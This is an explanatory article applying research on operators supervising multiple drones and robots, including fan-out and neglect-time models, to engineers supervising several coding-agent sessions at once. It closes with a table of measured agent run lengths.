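# What research on operators of multiple drones and robots says about supervising parallel coding agents

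## Supervisory control and parallel coding sessions

Supervisory control means directing an automated system through intermittent commands and feedback instead of operating it continuously. The operator of a modern drone, for example, often sets a destination, lets the autopilot fly there, and steps in when something needs a decision. Since the early 2000s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked how many drones or robots one person can supervise at once. Software engineers now face a similar question, because some of them run several coding agents side by side. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read code, change it and run tests, often for many minutes without help.

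A person supervising robots or coding agents oversees several semi-autonomous systems but can solve only one hard problem at a time. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, worked through a case with three self-driving cars. The cars can handle ordinary streets but not traffic circles, where a remote operator has to take over. The operator can drive only one car at a time, so somebody has to schedule the cars to keep any two from being in a circle at once. Two cars are easy to schedule on the example route, but a third is hard. If the cars take different routes, the problem becomes NP-complete, which in practice means searching through a great many combinations. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Gergely Orosz quotes in *New trend*, ran into the same limit with code. He runs several agents but can focus only on "reviewing and landing one significant change at a time".

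### What a supervisor does

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It acts, senses what happened and acts again, with only blanket authorization and occasional adjustment from the human. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary, even if it gets no feedback of its own. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again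 meets the strict definition, so it can keep working while the engineer looks elsewhere. An editor that expands one typed instruction into a block of code and then stops meets only the broad definition.

The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. These five steps repeat at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring come quickly, new instructions after an intervention come more slowly, and lessons feed back into planning over a long period. Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds diagnosing a problem as a sixth function, between monitoring and intervening. A supervisor of coding agents needs to do this when, for example, an agent repeatedly fails the same test.

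A supervisor cannot follow everything that happens in such a system, so they have to rely on it to some degree. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to them. An operator who distrusts it spends extra time checking low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand because it is quicker.

### The three control loops of a drone

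*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the work of controlling a drone into three nested loops.

The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable, for example by deciding how far to bank to correct for a gust. The next loop is navigation, which includes deciding which way to go around a no-fly zone and still reach the target on time. The outermost loop is mission management, where someone has to decide whether the truck on the camera is the right one, and whether to keep watching it or send the drone elsewhere. That takes judgment and experience, and in 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought automation could not generally provide them.

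Each outer loop depends on the loops inside it, so a good route is worthless if flight control fails. An operator who has to fly by hand therefore has little attention left for the other two loops, and Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone, to operators who lost track of this order of priority. In the earlier studies they compared of one person controlling several vehicles, every research team gave the innermost loop to an autopilot, mostly without remarking on it.

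Operators must also check that the aircraft itself is healthy, a task that spans all three loops. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five experienced military operators to do this for five simulated drones each by comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took thirteen minutes on average. With a display that showed all five drones' readings at once and marked each value as normal, borderline or faulty, the same operators needed two minutes per drone and noticed a fault after about five seconds, though they got no better at finding its source. The sample is small, but the change is large and came entirely from the display.

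Software work has roughly equivalent loops. The inner loop is writing code that runs, the middle loop is choosing which files to change and in what order, and the outer loop is deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough. An engineer with several sessions open has handed the inner loop and much of the middle loop to the agents.

### Reversing the ratio

Early drones did not save labour. According to Cummings and colleagues, the Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two, and that figure excludes everyone on the ground. *Provocation*, an essay by the psychologist Peter Hancock and colleagues, counts the whole team that launches, directs, recovers and maintains a single aircraft.

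Armed forces wanted to reverse this so that one person could control several vehicles, mainly to cut costs. Porat and colleagues explain that fewer operators mean less training and a smaller wage bill. Nickerson and Skiena argue that an expensive remote-controlled vehicle that still needs its own full-time operator has little if any financial advantage over one with a driver inside. In 2005, a Pentagon roadmap called for research into the conditions under which one pilot could control several aircraft. The Defense Department's later *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* called for more autonomy to reduce the "manpower burden", shorten decision times and rely less on constant high-speed radio links.

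Some researchers questioned the goal of having one person fly several drones. Hancock and colleagues thought that design could make this possible, but that this did not mean designers should aim for it. Porat and colleagues first looked for the largest number of drones one operator could handle, but ended up studying teams that share several drones, because teams generally did better than a single operator with the same number.

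### Span of control

Researchers borrowed the term "span of control" from management to describe the number of machines one person can handle. In management, it means the number of subordinates a manager can supervise effectively. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a monograph for the US Army War College, traces the idea to the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought the average brain works best when it handles three to six other brains.

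In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas offered an argument for keeping the number small. A manager, he reasoned, deals with each subordinate alone, with subordinates in groups, and with whatever the subordinates think of each other. With *n* subordinates, his count of these relationships comes to

*n* × (2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1)

which is 6 for two subordinates, 18 for three, 44 for four and 100 for five. The management writer Lyndall Urwick turned this into a rule: nobody can directly supervise more than five or six people "whose work interlocks".

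Companies largely ignored the fixed limit on how many people should report to one boss. In a 1951 survey of 100 large American firms, more than half of the presidents had nine or more people reporting to them. Rogers sides with the later theorists who dropped the fixed limit and argued that the right number depends on factors such as how similar the subordinates' jobs are, how well trained the subordinates are and how much authority the boss is willing to hand over.

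Engineers extended the phrase "span of control" to machines. Sheridan and Hennessy used it in 1984 when they conjectured that a wider span makes a layered control system feel more complex and raises the chance of losing control of it. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, by Sycara and Lewis, later described the problem of using more unmanned vehicles as one of "increasing the span of control" of their operators.

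Urwick's condition about interlocking work also applies to supervising robots. Sycara and Lewis classify robot tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, using the notation computer scientists use for algorithms. If the robots work independently, each needs the same attention, so effort grows in proportion to their number (O(*n*)). If the operator can mark an area on a map and send the whole group to search it, effort stays constant (O(1)). If the robots' actions depend on each other, effort grows faster than the number of robots (O(>*n*)). For example, when two robots push a box, a push at one corner calls for a correction at the other, which calls for another at the first. Sycara and Lewis expect this kind of control to be extremely difficult even for small teams.

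### A coding session

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) define parallel AI coding as running several independent agent sessions at once. A session is one run of an agent on one task, with its own conversation. Running three sessions was the most common arrangement among the 14 developers they interviewed. The developers usually worked in parallel to have something to do while an agent worked.

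In a typical session, the engineer writes a task, ideally with the relevant files, the constraints and a test of success. The agent works in its own copy of the code, often a git worktree, which is a second working folder attached to the same repository. It edits files, runs the tests and responds to the results until it finishes, gets stuck or needs an answer. The engineer then reviews the change and either sends it back or merges it into the shared code.

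Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but they don't make the tasks independent. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work in a single repository had taken longer than doing the tasks one by one would have. This is the box-pushing problem again, and 11 of the 14 developers tried to avoid it by splitting up the code or the tasks.

These developers usually stepped in when an agent finished a task, asked for clarification, hit an error, or was unexpectedly delayed. They most consistently missed the requests for clarification and the errors.

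Long and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional developer, Amelia, who has five tickets in two projects. The half-hour example below uses her tickets and the two questions one of her agents asks. The timings and other events are made up for this example, and she works in three plain terminal windows instead of the dashboard that Long and colleagues built. Session A fixes the page numbering in a list of support tickets, session B improves what users see when the list is empty, and session C makes a data-import tool retry after failures.

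| Minute | What needs attention | What Amelia does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three tasks to hand out | Writes the prompts and has all three sessions running by minute 6 |
| 7 | C asks whether to stop the import or skip the record when retries run out | Answers by minute 8 |
| 12 | B finishes | Starts reading its changes |
| 14 | C asks whether skipped records should count as an error when the program exits | Doesn't see it, because she is still reading B's code |
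| 17 | A stops with two failing tests | Doesn't see this either. Merges B at 19, finds C's question and answers it by 20, then opens A, where the tests expect the old page size. Tells the agent to update them by 22 |
| 25 | A finishes | Reviews the changes and merges them at 29 |
| 26 | C's test run, which should take two minutes, is overdue | Notices at minute 30 |

After Amelia hands out the work, the sessions need her attention six times, three of them while she is reading another session's code. Session C waits six minutes for a one-line answer. Session B has nothing to do after minute 19, and a fourth session would not have helped, because one of the two remaining tickets changes a file that A is still editing and the other consists of tests for behaviour that C has not finished building.

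A coding session can nearly always wait for its operator without anything crashing. In one of Nickerson and Skiena's variations, the cars can also wait, by pulling over before a traffic circle, and this makes planning much easier than when they must keep moving. When Amelia is slow to respond, she loses time but no aircraft, which is one reason to be careful about applying numbers from drone studies to coding agents.

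The comparison between the two jobs rests on four pairings. Each is a hypothesis, and the sections that follow test them against the evidence.

| Drones and robots | Coding agents | Where the match might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Session | A session can usually wait without harm |
| Command | Prompt | A prompt is free text, and the agent may misread it |
| Alert | Input request | An agent can go wrong without asking anything |
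| Mission result | Merged change | Later work builds on merged code, so a missed mistake can spread |

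## The fan-out equation

Fan-out is the number of robots, or coding sessions, that one person can supervise effectively at once. The usual formula comes from two Brigham Young University papers. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defined the quantities, and *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the formula by having students race simulated robots through mazes. The formula is a ratio of how long a robot works on its own to how long a person takes to set it going again, so the higher the ratio, the more robots one person can run.

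### From neglect time to fan-out

A robot has to cross a field of trees and rocks to reach a target. The operator gives it a direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. Olsen and Goodrich measure its effectiveness by how fast it approaches the target, and plot this against the time since the operator last paid attention to it. On a single leg, the robot is fully effective until it stops. Averaged over many legs of different lengths, effectiveness declines gradually. Neglect time (NT) is how long this average takes to fall to the lowest level the operator will accept.

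The operator then has to attend to the robot until it is working acceptably again, which takes the interaction time (IT). One full cycle lasts IT + NT, and the operator is busy for only part of it. Olsen and Goodrich call that part the robot attention demand:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

The rest of the cycle is free time, 1 − RAD. If each robot takes up a fraction RAD of the operator's time, then the operator runs out of time at

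FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT

Suppose a coding session runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of an engineer's attention. Its attention demand is 5/25, or 0.2, so the engineer has 80% of their time free and the fan-out is five.

An operator can raise fan-out by making the robot last longer alone or by making each interaction shorter, but improving one often worsens the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a very long time, but writing the orders would take so long that the operator would be worse off. An engineer who spends an hour on a specification so that an agent can work alone for an hour has a fan-out of two, which is lower than with the 5-minute interactions above. A long neglect time can also be worthless. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle,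 but it reaches the target no sooner. Similarly, a slower coding agent would let an engineer keep more sessions open without finishing any more work.

Free time is hard to observe, since a person who looks idle may be thinking about the robot. Researchers therefore often give people a second task and measure how much of it they get done. *Plan or not* (2014) used puzzles as the second task during a search-and-rescue exercise, and calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. These figures correspond to an attention demand of about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without. Rounding down to whole robots, one person could handle two robots that plan or one that does not.

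### Two versions of the equation

An operator can also watch a robot while it works. Someone who doubts the robot's odometer may follow it to the end of a leg to make sure that it stops in time. That robot is active, but nobody is neglecting it. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), the time a robot makes effective progress after a command, watched or not, until it stops, finishes or receives a new command. They relate it to neglect time by

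AT = O × IT + NT

where O, the overlap, is the share of interaction time in which the robot is also active. Their fan-out equation is

FO = AT / IT

and putting the first formula into the second gives

FO = O + NT/IT

A car moves nearly all the time that someone is steering it, so its overlap is about 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so its fan-out is barely above 1, and one person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so its overlap is 0, but after a day of setup it may run for months.

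Later papers usually write FO = NT/IT + 1. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the equation by counting robots. During one robot's neglect time, the operator can deal with NT/IT other robots, and the added 1 is the first robot. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the operator can manage four robots.

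The two versions agree when the overlap is 1. When it is 0, they differ by one, because NT/IT + 1 counts every robot in the rotation, including the one the operator is attending to, while NT/IT counts only those working. With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, an engineer can keep five sessions in rotation. At any moment, four are working while the engineer attends to the fifth.

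Coding sessions usually have an overlap near 0, because an agent that has finished or asked a question does nothing while the engineer reads and types. This idle time matters most when fan-out is low. If neglect and interaction both take 10 minutes, the formula allows two sessions, but only one agent is working at any time.

One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed said that with five or six sessions open he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". If that is right, the sessions took up all his attention, and each used between a sixth and a fifth of it. This is one person's impression, but engineers can estimate their own fan-out from a similar observation without timing anything.

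Researchers still use the ratio for robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a single robot learning four tasks and calculated how busy ten such robots would keep one person. On the most demanding task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten would keep a person busy 31% of the time. On the least demanding task, the figure was 8.5%. By the same calculation, a fully occupied person could look after 32 robots on the most demanding task and 117 on the least demanding. The paper does not make this extrapolation, and it warns that the averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

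### What interaction time consists of

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and selecting one, recovering the context of what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and expressing the solution as a command. With a single robot on a desktop screen, the last two take up nearly all of the interaction time. With several robots, the operator also has to monitor and switch context, and both should take longer as the number of robots grows. Fan-out and interaction time therefore depend on each other, and a fan-out estimate for ten robots based on the interaction time of one is likely to be too high.

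Software can help the operator select a robot, but Olsen and Goodrich found a drawback in each method. The system can present the robots in strict rotation, which requires no effort from the operator but may bring up a healthy robot while another is stuck. It can show a summary of all the robots and let the operator pick, which gives better choices but takes longer with every robot added. Or it can calculate which robot needs attention most, which works only as well as the measure it uses. If the measure is lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will come up repeatedly, even though it might be best to abandon it. A dashboard that ranks coding sessions by time since their last progress would have the same fault.

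Olsen and Goodrich suspected that recovering context was "probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out", however capable the robots became. Recovering context is harder when the robots differ, because the operator has to recall what each robot can do as well as where it is. Having the system choose the next robot may make it harder still, since the operator doesn't know why the system chose that one. Developers have an equivalent problem before they read any code, because they have to remember which terminal window belongs to which task, as Long and colleagues mention.

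Problem solving depends mostly on how hard the task is and how well the operator understands and trusts the robot, and little on the number of robots. An operator who does not know what a robot can do will plan every step for it and set it short, cautious goals, which also cuts the robot's neglect time. Expressing the command is usually the smallest part of interaction time. Operators can shrink it further by sending one command to several robots, which spreads the interaction time across all of them, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out. An engineer does something similar by putting project rules in a file that every session reads.

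The list does not include judging finished work. In the maze, a robot's task is done once it touches a target, but code has to be read and tested before anyone can rely on it, and more code takes longer to read and test.

### The robot races

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because most of the interaction happens in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood therefore tested the equation indirectly, using three kinds of simulated robot that differed in intelligence but had the same controls. If FO = AT/IT holds, and interaction time depends on the controls, then dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same number for all three. They called this number interaction effort rather than interaction time because they trusted it for comparing designs but not as an exact measurement.

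To measure fan-out, they gave each person far more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average. The more obvious method, adding robots until performance stops improving, would have required a separate set of trials for every team size.

The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot deflected off obstacles as long as it could get closer to the goal, but got trapped in dead ends. The planning robot could see a certain distance around itself and worked out the shortest path within that area. People steered each robot by dragging its goal, a small square, around a map. Parts of the maze no robot had visited stayed dark.

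In early trials Olsen and Wood paid students individually, and some of them simply waited out the time. So they put eight people in a room with identical screens and mazes and gave cash prizes to the first three in each race. Each person ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other kinds, for a total of 64 trials. There were 18 robots and 10 targets to touch. Obstacles filled 35% of the maze in this competition and 22% in a second one that was otherwise the same.

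| Robot | Fan-out, 35% | Activity time, 35% | Effort, 35% | Fan-out, 22% | Activity time, 22% | Effort, 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the harder maze, fan-out more than tripled from the simple robot to the planning robot, while effort stayed near 3. In the easier maze, the planning robots reached a fan-out of 9.09. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the robots in either maze, but this does not show that effort was equal. In the easier maze, the highest effort figure is about a quarter above the lowest.

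The effort figure is the average gap between commands. Every command starts one spell of activity, so fan-out, the average number of active robots, is the rate of commands multiplied by the average length of a spell. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average gap. This is arithmetic and holds however people behave, apart from small effects at the start and end of a run, so what the races tested was whether people give commands at the same pace when their robots get smarter. Roughly speaking, they did. Any time a student spent doing nothing also counts as effort, which is why the prizes mattered.

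A third competition used the harder maze on a smaller display, 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200, so people had to scroll. Effort rose by 46% for the simple robots, 25% for the bouncing ones and 26% for the planning ones. Olsen and Wood wanted a measure that would get worse when the interface did, and effort met that requirement. But effort no longer matched across the three types of robot, even though they still shared the same controls. The simple robots had a fan-out of only 1.12, and the recordings showed people steering one robot almost continuously, with hardly any planning.

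The fourth competition varied the robots' speed. A faster robot hits an obstacle sooner, so its neglect time falls even though its intelligence and controls stay the same.

| Speed | Fan-out, simple | Fan-out, bouncing | Activity time, simple | Activity time, bouncing | Effort, simple | Effort, bouncing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.54 | 4.44 | 7.21 | 13.54 | 3.05 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 3.11 | 3.51 | 9.60 | 3.09 | 3.10 |
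| 9 | 0.89 | 1.97 | 3.26 | 5.76 | 3.67 | 2.94 |
| 12 | not run | 1.82 | not run | 4.42 | not run | 2.51 |
| 15 | not run | 1.62 | not run | 4.04 | not run | 2.53 |

Fan-out fell as robot speed rose, which the equation predicts. With the fastest simple robots it dropped below 1, meaning people could not keep even one robot moving all the time, and effort jumped again. With the bouncing robots, effort drifted down from 3.51 to about 2.5 as fan-out fell. Olsen and Wood take this as a sign that monitoring and switching add to effort, as they had predicted, since fewer active robots need less of both. But in the easier maze, the highest fan-out went with the lowest effort, which points the other way. They also thought that smarter robots take some of the problem solving off the operator, which could have hidden the extra monitoring, but the races cannot separate the two effects.

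Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it kept going. The results were consistently too high. In practice, people saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they gave the robots short goals because they did not trust them with long ones. The longest task that a coding agent can complete alone in a test is also measured without a user, so it will probably overstate how long an engineer leaves the agent alone.

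### Task saturation

Sometimes an operator could supervise more robots but has no useful work for them. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and attribute it either to too few jobs, as when three robots chase two targets, or to a space too crowded for more robots to work in.

Both occurred in the maze. In the first trials, all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way. Once the leading robots had moved off, people concentrated on them and left the others behind. Olsen and Wood had to spread the robots around the edge to get a useful measurement. They also dropped a version with the whole maze visible, because driving to targets already in view was too small a job to keep many robots busy. Even in the dark maze, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run as the unexplored area shrank.

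*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reports what looks like the same thing happening when a second person joined the operator. Operators had six bomb-sniffing robots and five buildings to search. Someone working alone kept 3.47 robots active on average, but each member of a pair kept only 2.19. After 20 minutes, the lone operators had found 5 bombs each and the pairs 3.56 per person, a difference that was not statistically significant. People in pairs kept fewer robots active because each had less to do, not because they had become worse supervisors.

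A low fan-out can therefore reflect the task rather than the person. In Amelia's half-hour, for example, she had a few free minutes after minute 22, but there was no ticket that session B could start.

### Measuring the curves with one robot

Olsen and Wood needed a group of people and a fleet of robots to estimate fan-out. Crandall and colleagues wanted to predict it from measurements of one robot at a time, using two curves. The first shows how a robot's performance falls while the operator neglects it, and the second shows how it recovers once the operator attends to it again. Recovery usually starts after a delay, during which the operator is working out what is going on and the robot's performance may still be falling.

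Choosing a minimum performance level fixes both neglect time and interaction time. The operator has to return early enough for the robot to recover before it falls below that level. A higher minimum improves average performance but shortens neglect time, so a fan-out figure applies only to a particular standard of work. For example, an engineer who accepts rougher code can run more sessions.

To draw the curves, the researchers needed a measure of performance at every instant. They divided how much closer the robot got to its goal in a short interval by the distance it could have covered in that time at its top speed of 30 inches per second. A robot driving directly away from the goal at full speed scores −1.

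They then used secondary tasks to make people neglect the robot for known lengths of time. Each participant worked with the robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button. The computer then stopped them from interacting with that robot for a set time, up to 60 seconds, while they steered a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic. Forty students took part in 120 ten-minute sessions. They controlled the robots by joystick, by telling them what to do at the next junction, or by setting a series of waypoints.

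After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with waypoints were still at about 40% of capacity, while those under the other two kinds of control had fallen to zero or close to it. The joystick, however, brought a robot to peak performance within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the other methods, as Crandall and Goodrich report in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*. When the team repeated the comparison with a real robot in a condemned building, waypoints again held up better under neglect, but junction commands reached higher performance. This was largely because the robot's estimate of its position was often wrong, so it missed the waypoints.

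In principle, the method would also work for coding agents. Researchers could lock engineers out of a session for 5, 10 or 30 minutes, then measure how much useful work the agent had done and how long the engineers needed to get it back on course. The hard part would be scoring performance, because no map shows how far a half-finished change is from being correct.

### Mixed teams

The basic equation assumes that all sessions are alike, which they rarely are. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues instead test whether the team is feasible by checking that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. The earlier *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses a looser test, which requires only that the attention demands of all the robots add up to no more than 1.

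The two tests can give different results. Suppose that one session runs for 40 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review, while another runs for 4 minutes and then needs a 2-minute answer. Their attention demands are 0.20 and 0.33, which add up to 0.53, so the pair easily passes the looser test. It fails the stricter one because the second session will run out of instructions 4 minutes into the 10-minute review. The engineer can let that session wait or interrupt the review. Later versions of the model add a penalty for switching, which makes interrupting less attractive.

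The stricter test can also be too strict, because it requires the operator to attend to all the other robots within each robot's neglect time, even those that could wait for hours.

Crandall and colleagues checked their predictions with teams of three robots. Thirteen people supplied the curves for two kinds of control, the junction commands and a more autonomous mode in which the robot explored its own way to a marked area. Another 24 people then ran every mix of the two in mazes of three difficulties, until each team had collected nine goals. Predicted and actual times were close in the simple mazes. In the difficult ones, teams made up mostly of the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had parked one robot in each region and waited for a goal to appear nearby. The model did not allow for this because it treated each robot's job as separate. Even so,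 it ranked the teams by speed almost perfectly, which may be enough for choosing between set-ups.

Predicting the right number of robots proved harder. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. They performed best with between four and six. Crandall and Cummings then calculated NT/IT + 1 from the measurements at each team size, and the result rose almost linearly with the number of robots. Interaction time barely changed, but neglect time was much longer in larger teams, because people with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes while people with eight let them run. Only the measurements from six and eight robots gave a result in the right range. Adjusting for waiting time made the predictions more consistent across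 team sizes but too low.

An engineer could easily make this mistake. With two sessions open, they have time to watch both and interrupt often, so the neglect time they measure is short and a third session seems like too many to manage. With six open, the same agents might run uninterrupted for much longer.

### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes that tasks are independent. Crandall and colleagues call tasks independent when no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Robots pushing a box together do not meet this condition, because the operator cannot attend to one and ignore the rest. Coding sessions that edit the same code do not meet it either, but sessions in separate projects nearly do.

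Measuring neglect time also requires a known performance threshold to mark when it ends. Olsen and Goodrich admit that measures of current progress "can be very wrong", since a robot may be moving quickly towards the target but into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent may pass one test after another while working from a misread request. Its neglect time ended when it misread the request, but the engineer may think it ended when the agent stopped.

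The equation also assumes that the operator always leaves and returns to each robot at exactly the right moment. Whetten and colleagues call this "a severe limitation", since real people linger and get distracted. At the calculated fan-out, the robots take up all of the operator's time, which leaves none for such delays. In their simulation, an operator who could manage at most ten robots got the best total performance with about five, because the spare time was used to attend to robots before their performance declined. They note that the exact figure depends on the simulation's settings, but the result is a reason to treat fan-out as an upper limit rather than a target.

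Finally, the equation assumes that interaction time is the same however long the robot has been alone. The recovery curves of Crandall and colleagues allow it to vary, because a robot whose performance has dropped further may take longer to recover. If interaction time grows with neglect time, doubling how long an agent can work alone will not double the number of agents one engineer can supervise. If the two grow in proportion, the number will not rise at all.

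## How long a vehicle or an agent can be left alone

Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine, so Olsen and Wood got neglect times that were too long when they timed their robots with no user present. They concluded that neglect time depends on what the robot can do, how complex its task is, and how well the user understands its abilities.

The task made a difference in the races, where robots kept going for longer in the maze with fewer obstacles. The user's effect is harder to determine. The simulated robots never crashed or fell into holes, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and so leave them alone for shorter periods.

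A measured neglect time therefore mixes how long the machine can work unaided with how long the person believes it can. Suppose an engineer goes back to a coding agent every five minutes. The agent may really go astray after five minutes, or it may be able to work for an hour, but the engineer doesn't know this or doesn't want to risk it. The measured neglect time is five minutes in both cases. A better model would help in the first case, but in the second it would change nothing until the engineer came to trust it.

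### Potential and actual fan-out

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) replaces neglect time with two quantities, the time a robot can operate without help and the time a human estimates it can. The first sets the potential fan-out, an upper limit. The actual fan-out depends on both the robot and the person, and it falls further below the limit as the gap between the estimated and real times widens. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could run, and the new model came closer.

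To measure the gap, researchers need to know what the person expected. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game, based on escape rooms, that records the player's expectations during play. The player sends robots to find coloured keys and carry them to locks on a map before time runs out, which is impossible with only one robot. Each time the player deals with a robot, they estimate how long it will work without them. The game then counts down from that estimate, and the overview map shows a path projected from the estimate instead of the robot's real movements, so the player cannot correct a bad guess by watching the map.

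The robots in this version travel in straight lines, so distance divided by speed gives the actual time each one can work alone. Every second, the game also records how many robots are active, and researchers can compare that number with each fan-out model's prediction.

A second version has walls, traffic, and agents that plan their own routes and accept a queue of tasks. When a player interrupts one of these agents, the researchers can't know exactly how long it would have kept going, so they estimate this by adding the time it had already worked alone to the time its planned path would still have taken. They warn that heavy traffic can make the estimate inaccurate. Of the 17 earlier simulations that Perkins and colleagues reviewed, only five tried to control and measure how long an agent worked independently.

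The new model also did better than two older ones in a follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), which made the environment, the robots and the interactions less predictable. After a correction for measurement error, the new model's predictions had an upper limit, while the older models' predictions did not. With the ordinary ratio NT/IT, for example, halving a very short interaction time doubles the predicted number of robots, however large the result.

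Perkins's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in which the new model predicted the measured fan-out, the number of robots a person can run, significantly better than the older models did. Perkins concludes that fan-out depends on both the robots' autonomy and how well their capability matches the person's way of dividing attention. The dissertation also extends the model to robots that a person commands in groups.

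"Way of dividing attention" is broader than "estimate", and probably more realistic. An engineer may be sure that an agent can run for an hour and still check it after ten minutes, because a mistake would be serious or because the engineer has nothing else to do. So how soon people return is only indirect evidence of how long they think an agent can be left alone.

The evidence for the split comes from one research group and from simulations. The escape-room game also counts any active robot as performing acceptably. This assumption is reasonable for a robot carrying a key across a map, but not for a coding agent that has misread its request.

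### Checking too often and staying away too long

Even the ordinary fan-out equation shows the harm a wrong estimate can do. The two cases below apply that equation, not the formula that Perkins and colleagues tested, to made-up timings.

In the first case, an agent can work well for 40 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review and new instructions. One cycle lasts 45 minutes, so the potential fan-out is 45/5, or nine sessions. But the engineer doesn't trust the agent to work alone that long and checks it every 5 minutes, or seven times per run. Each check takes a minute, during which the agent keeps working. The engineer now spends 12 minutes on each cycle instead of 5, so fan-out drops to 45/12, or 3.75.

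A better model would hardly help this engineer. If it let the agent run for 80 minutes, the potential fan-out would rise to 17. But if the engineer looked at the agent every 5 minutes, they would spend 20 minutes of each 85-minute cycle on it, and the actual fan-out would be 4.25.

In the second case, the engineer leaves for 40 minutes, but the agent misreads the request and goes wrong after 10. It keeps editing files and running tests, so it still looks busy. The equation again gives nine sessions, but each is productive for only 10 minutes of every 45, so on average two of the nine are doing useful work at any given time.

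An engineer who came back after 10 minutes could supervise only three sessions, and on average two of them would be doing useful work. Staying away longer adds six open sessions but no useful output. This assumes that half an hour of mistaken work takes no longer to sort out than a fresh mistake. If the engineer needs 10 minutes instead of 5 to find the error and undo its effects, they can supervise only five sessions with the longer absence, and together those sessions do the useful work of one.

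Engineers who check too often notice the lost time because it is their own. If they stay away too long, they lose agent time instead and may not notice until the review. A quick look at minute 10 would be unnecessary if the agent is on track but would save half an hour if it isn't, and the engineer can't know in advance which is true. One compromise is to check once early on, when a misread request may already be visible, and then leave the agent alone.

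### How long coding agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of each turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts on a message until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collects records of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026.

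| Records | Median run | Average run | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code | About 45 seconds | No figure | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues: Copilot | 63 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 1 in 10 lasted over 6.5 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues: Claude Code and Codex | No figure | 4.3 minutes | 1 in 10 lasted over 6.4 minutes |

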